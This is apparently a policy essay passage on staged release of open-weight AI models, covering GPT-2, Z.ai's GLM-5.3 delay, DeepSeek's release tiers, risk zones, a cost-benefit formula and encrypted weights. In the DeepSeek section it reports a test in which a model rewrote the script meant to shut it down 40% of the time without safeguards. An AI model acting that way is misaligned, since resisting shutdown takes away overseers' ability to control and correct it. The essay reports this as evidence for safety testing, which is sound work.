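Insurance might compensate a patient whom Heron harms, but it can't recall the model. The flaw would have been much easier to deal with in December, when the Montreal company still had the only copy. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it can't withdraw them once they are public.

Public weights cannot be recalled, so testing should come before their release. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, tests the model between them and leaves the public download until last. These tests are equivalent to the confirmatory trial in conditional drug approval, except that the trial comes after the first sales. Staged release makes people who would use the weights well wait longer for them.

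### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company made four sizes of the model and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

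OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell studied whether the model's text could deceive people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse, but little sign that the people involved could carry it out. They admitted that governments and skilled criminals would be harder to spot.

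Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI accepted that motivated people could reproduce its results no matter what it withheld.

Each early stage of GPT-2's release put out a smaller model that could not be recalled, and tests on those models might have missed an ability that only the largest had. Later developers have more often staged access to a single model, offering it first through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it.

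The developer usually decides who gets early access, and testers may worry about losing it if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the testers instead. A certificate issuer could make that choice.

By 2023, staged release was one of several recognised options. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed it second on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Stages had no standard length, but serious research into a model's effects on society generally took several weeks, and sometimes months or years.

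### GLM-5.3 and its two-week wait

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended it to become so much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-defended software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

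Z.ai first let selected security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and then published the weights. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

A two-week wait was probably too short. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Around the launch, baeke.info (2026) counted 53 that the company had disclosed and 2,383 that it was still keeping secret to give the software's makers time to fix them, which is often up to 90 days. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could use the model to look for the same flaws. A better rule would have tied the release to the repairs, for instance by waiting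 until the makers had fixed most of the serious flaws.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells hosted models, so it benefits if customers believe this. There was also some evidence against his warning. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 could not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. That result is only partly reassuring about GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 scored just 32.2% on the benchmark overall.

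### What each stage can find out

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the AI company published in July 2026, gives the fullest account of what the stages are for:

- Defenders get early access through the company's servers, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems and patch them.
- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model, for example into a tool that detects attacks.
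- Vetted safety researchers can examine the weights directly and study how the safeguards fail.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model.
- The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful of these for a certifier. Customers can write their own training procedure, but the provider keeps the weights and can end a customer's access. Somebody could have tried the $200 attack on Heron through hosted fine-tuning, and the Montreal company could have closed the account and cancelled the release. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step, but the argument doesn't depend on whose service people use.

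The company has promised a more detailed framework, but it hasn't yet said what evidence should move a model to the next stage or hold it back. Without such rules, a developer can complete every stage, find something alarming and still publish the weights.

### Three zones, and a model that turns red too late

Concordia AI and Z.ai went further in November 2026 with the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones.

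| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even in versions that others have stripped of safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted people or particular uses, or hosts the model while deciding |
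| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

A hosted model can stay in the yellow zone permanently, because the provider keeps checking customers and filtering requests. An open-weight model is there only until its weights are released, and before then the developer has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without those controls.

The framework also covers a model that enters the red zone after its release. The developer can't suspend anything by then, so "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". In Heron's case, that would mean platforms taking down the files, hospitals patching their networks and investigators tracing derivatives. The framework doesn't assign these jobs to anyone, and it treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. A developer could fill part of this gap before release by agreeing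 with the main platforms and inference providers on what each would do if the model entered the red zone.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access. Z.ai made the model and helped write the framework, so this is not an independent assessment of the company's conduct.

### Separate approvals for hosting and for release

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 under which it approves a model's hosted service and its open weights separately, so it can approve a model for hosting without approving the release of its weights.

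A provider's safeguards can make a large difference to how a model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI had recently tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek will now test models without those safeguards before publishing their weights.

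Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after its ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat that model but fall short of the leading hosted ones. They need extra analysis, protective measures and the approval of an ethics committee.
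- L3 models match or beat the leading hosted models. DeepSeek can publish them only if it has recorded a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek assigns each model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still be rated L3 for cyberattacks. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that for L2 models, the company prioritizes protective measures that keep working after release.

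Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The committee's members come from the company's own teams, although it may invite outside experts.

An independent certifier could require separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Suppose the testing body had given Heron only a hosting certificate in January, and had made a release certificate depend on six months of hosted use, including attacks by independent testers with fine-tuning access. If a tester had found the $200 attack in March, the testing body could have revoked the hosting certificate and the company could have switched Heron off. The drawback is that the student in Warsaw and everyone else who wanted a private copy would have gone without one during those months.

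### When waiting pays

Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends on five quantities. Waiting pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that the stage finds it, *H* the harm the flaw would do after an open release, *b* the benefit that people lose for each month without the weights, and *t* the number of months.

Suppose, using invented figures, that having the weights for a month provides one unit of benefit. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would do 200 units of harm, and that a three-month stage before the weights are public has a 60% chance of finding it. Waiting would prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 units of harm and lose 3 units of benefit, so the developer should wait.

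| Case | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Does a three-month wait pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Hosted model that the provider can switch off, so that *H* is only 10 | 0.3 | 3 | No |
| Open weights, but 70% of the harm would happen anyway | 1.8 | 3 | No |
| The same, with hosted access during the wait, so that *b* is only 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

The first two rows show how irreversibility affects the decision. The flaw is equally likely in both, but a provider that discovers it late can still prevent most of the damage.

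In the third row, most of the harm would have happened without this release, through other models or tools. A possible answer, from the fourth row, is that if people can use the hosted version in the meantime, they lose only the extra benefits of having the weights, such as privacy or offline use.

A shorter wait can be worthwhile even when a long one isn't, because testers tend to find the obvious problems first. Suppose they have a 35% chance of finding the flaw within one month, 50% within two and 60% within three, and each month of delay loses 1 unit. In the first row's case, the first month avoids 3.5 units of harm, the second avoids 1.5, and the third avoids 1, which only breaks even. If just 30% of the harm is extra, the first month avoids 1.05 units and is barely worthwhile, but the second avoids 0.45 and isn't. A developer that accepts the third row's figures should therefore wait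 about a month before publishing.

The sum assumes that the developer will act on what it finds. It also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. For example, the patients of a hospital under attack may never have wanted the weights. Nobody can measure *p* or *H* well, and a company in a hurry can easily choose low values. A certifier should therefore ask for the estimates in writing before the stage begins.

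### The marginal-risk case for release

The best argument against waiting, given in the third row, is that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, withholding a model that explains how to pick locks prevents few burglaries if the library already has a book on it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The same year, as Toh and Jain summarise it, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act if their abilities grew.

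Thinking Machines relied on marginal risk when it published its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests, brought in four outside organisations, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests. Even those versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what people could already get from downloadable open-weight models, so delaying Inkling for months would have protected hardly anyone.

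The argument is weaker for the strongest models than it was in 2024. *Beyond the Binary* cites an Epoch AI estimate from that year that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI more recently found a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills, which isn't directly comparable but leaves defenders little time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. If the lag AISI found holds, an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive between August and November.

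The model a developer chooses as its baseline also matters a great deal. A hosted model is a poor baseline because its provider can still shut it down, so an open-weight model that only matches it adds some risk.

Other open-weight models are a fairer baseline, but that baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total risk rises by 63%. The *Framework* therefore advises developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model. DeepSeek's tiers have the same problem, because its next model can drop from L2 to L1 if a rival publishes a stronger one.

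Revocation also doesn't lower the baseline against which marginal risk is measured. Criminals can still download Heron after the testing body revokes its certificate, so a second model that is just as good at attacking hospitals has almost no marginal risk. A certifier that looked only at marginal risk would have to approve it. To avoid this, the certifier could require a model to stay below a fixed danger threshold to get a release certificate, and use marginal risk only to decide how long the stages last.

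### Who controls the wait

Staged release gives developers power over who can use a new technology and when. Solaiman warned that large companies already shape the field because they have the data and computing power, and that limiting access leaves the critical decisions with them. Partners given early access also gain a head start. If a big security company gets GLM-5.3 before its small competitors, it learns first which products are vulnerable.

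This is a strong objection to stages that never end. Toh and Jain would permanently keep the most capable models off public download sites and give access only to vetted organisations. That may be right for a few models, but it is not staged release.

For a temporary stage, a board independent of the developer could set a review date and choose the testers, including universities, small firms and people outside the richest countries. If the stage ends automatically on that date, it only delays the release, and the developer may publish a model that failed its tests. But the stage may last for ever if it ends only when the developer feels ready. The certifier could require the developer either to publish the weights on the review date or to explain publicly what it still needs to learn.

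### Rivals and leaks

Waiting achieves less if someone else publishes an equally dangerous model first. *Beyond the Binary* pointed out in 2025 that one company could freely publish what another had judged too dangerous. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States will lose the open-weight field to Chinese labs unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. On this view, when a cautious American developer holds back a model, its users turn to a Chinese developer that takes less care.

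The calculation can include rivals. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a competitor publishes a similar model within the three months and the harm happens anyway. The harm avoided falls from 6 units to 4, which is still more than the 3 units lost by waiting. That loss would also be smaller, because the competitor's model would provide some of the benefit that people were waiting for. The developer loses customers, but this matters much more to its investors than to the public.

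Z.ai has delayed one release and DeepSeek has written rules for its future ones, so the view of Chinese labs as reckless is also becoming outdated. But both acted voluntarily, and either could stop if a competitor gained from moving faster.

Leaks are a more practical difficulty. In 2022, Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion through its own servers before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after about a week. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable for this reason, although they still put up a barrier.

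A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the weights on its own machines until the last stage of the release. Researchers who need to examine the weights can do so there. The developer should also record the files' hashes and draft an advisory before any outsider gets access, so that if the model does leak, platforms will at least know what to look for.

### Weights that could be switched off

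A release would need less caution if the developer could take it back. Engineers have proposed publishing weights in encrypted form, so that people could download the file but run it only with permission. It might work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the result.
2. A user's chip proves to a key server that it is a genuine chip of an approved type.
3. The server checks that the model's certificate is still valid and sends a key that only that chip can use.
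4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.
5. The key expires after, say, 30 days, and the chip has to ask for another.

To revoke the model, the issuer would stop the server from sending keys. Every copy would stop working within 30 days, including those whose owners are unknown. This is the closest proposal yet to a true recall of weights.

The *Framework* calls encrypted weights and keys held on the chip conceptually promising, but says that nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

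| Method | What the developer can take back | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Everything | In ordinary commercial use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Everything, including customers' versions | In commercial use |
| Gated download | Permission, but not the copies | In use, with a history of leaks |
| Withheld modules | The dangerous part, which never leaves the developer | Small experiments |
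| Encrypted weights with hardware keys | The ability to run any copy that is still encrypted | Not demonstrated at frontier scale |

A developer could also withhold one module of a model. During training, it would try to confine a dangerous ability to that module, then publish the rest. It could give vetted users access to the withheld module through its own servers and revoke that access later. If the separation were imperfect, the published weights would retain some of the ability.

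A more serious weakness of encryption is that a single leak is permanent. Suppose 1,000 organisations run an encrypted model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone extract the decrypted weights. The chance that at least one does so in the first year is about 63%. With ten organisations it is only 1%, but few people would call a model open if only ten organisations could run it. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* predicts that some future weights may go only to verified users, and encryption would suit that arrangement better than a public release.

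The operator of the key server would gain the power that open weights are supposed to spread. It could cut off a critic or a foreign hospital as easily as a criminal, and a fault in the server could stop every copy at once. Users would need permission to modify the model, since fine-tuning requires access to the weights. A hospital that keeps its computers offline would need keys that stay valid much longer, which would delay any revocation.
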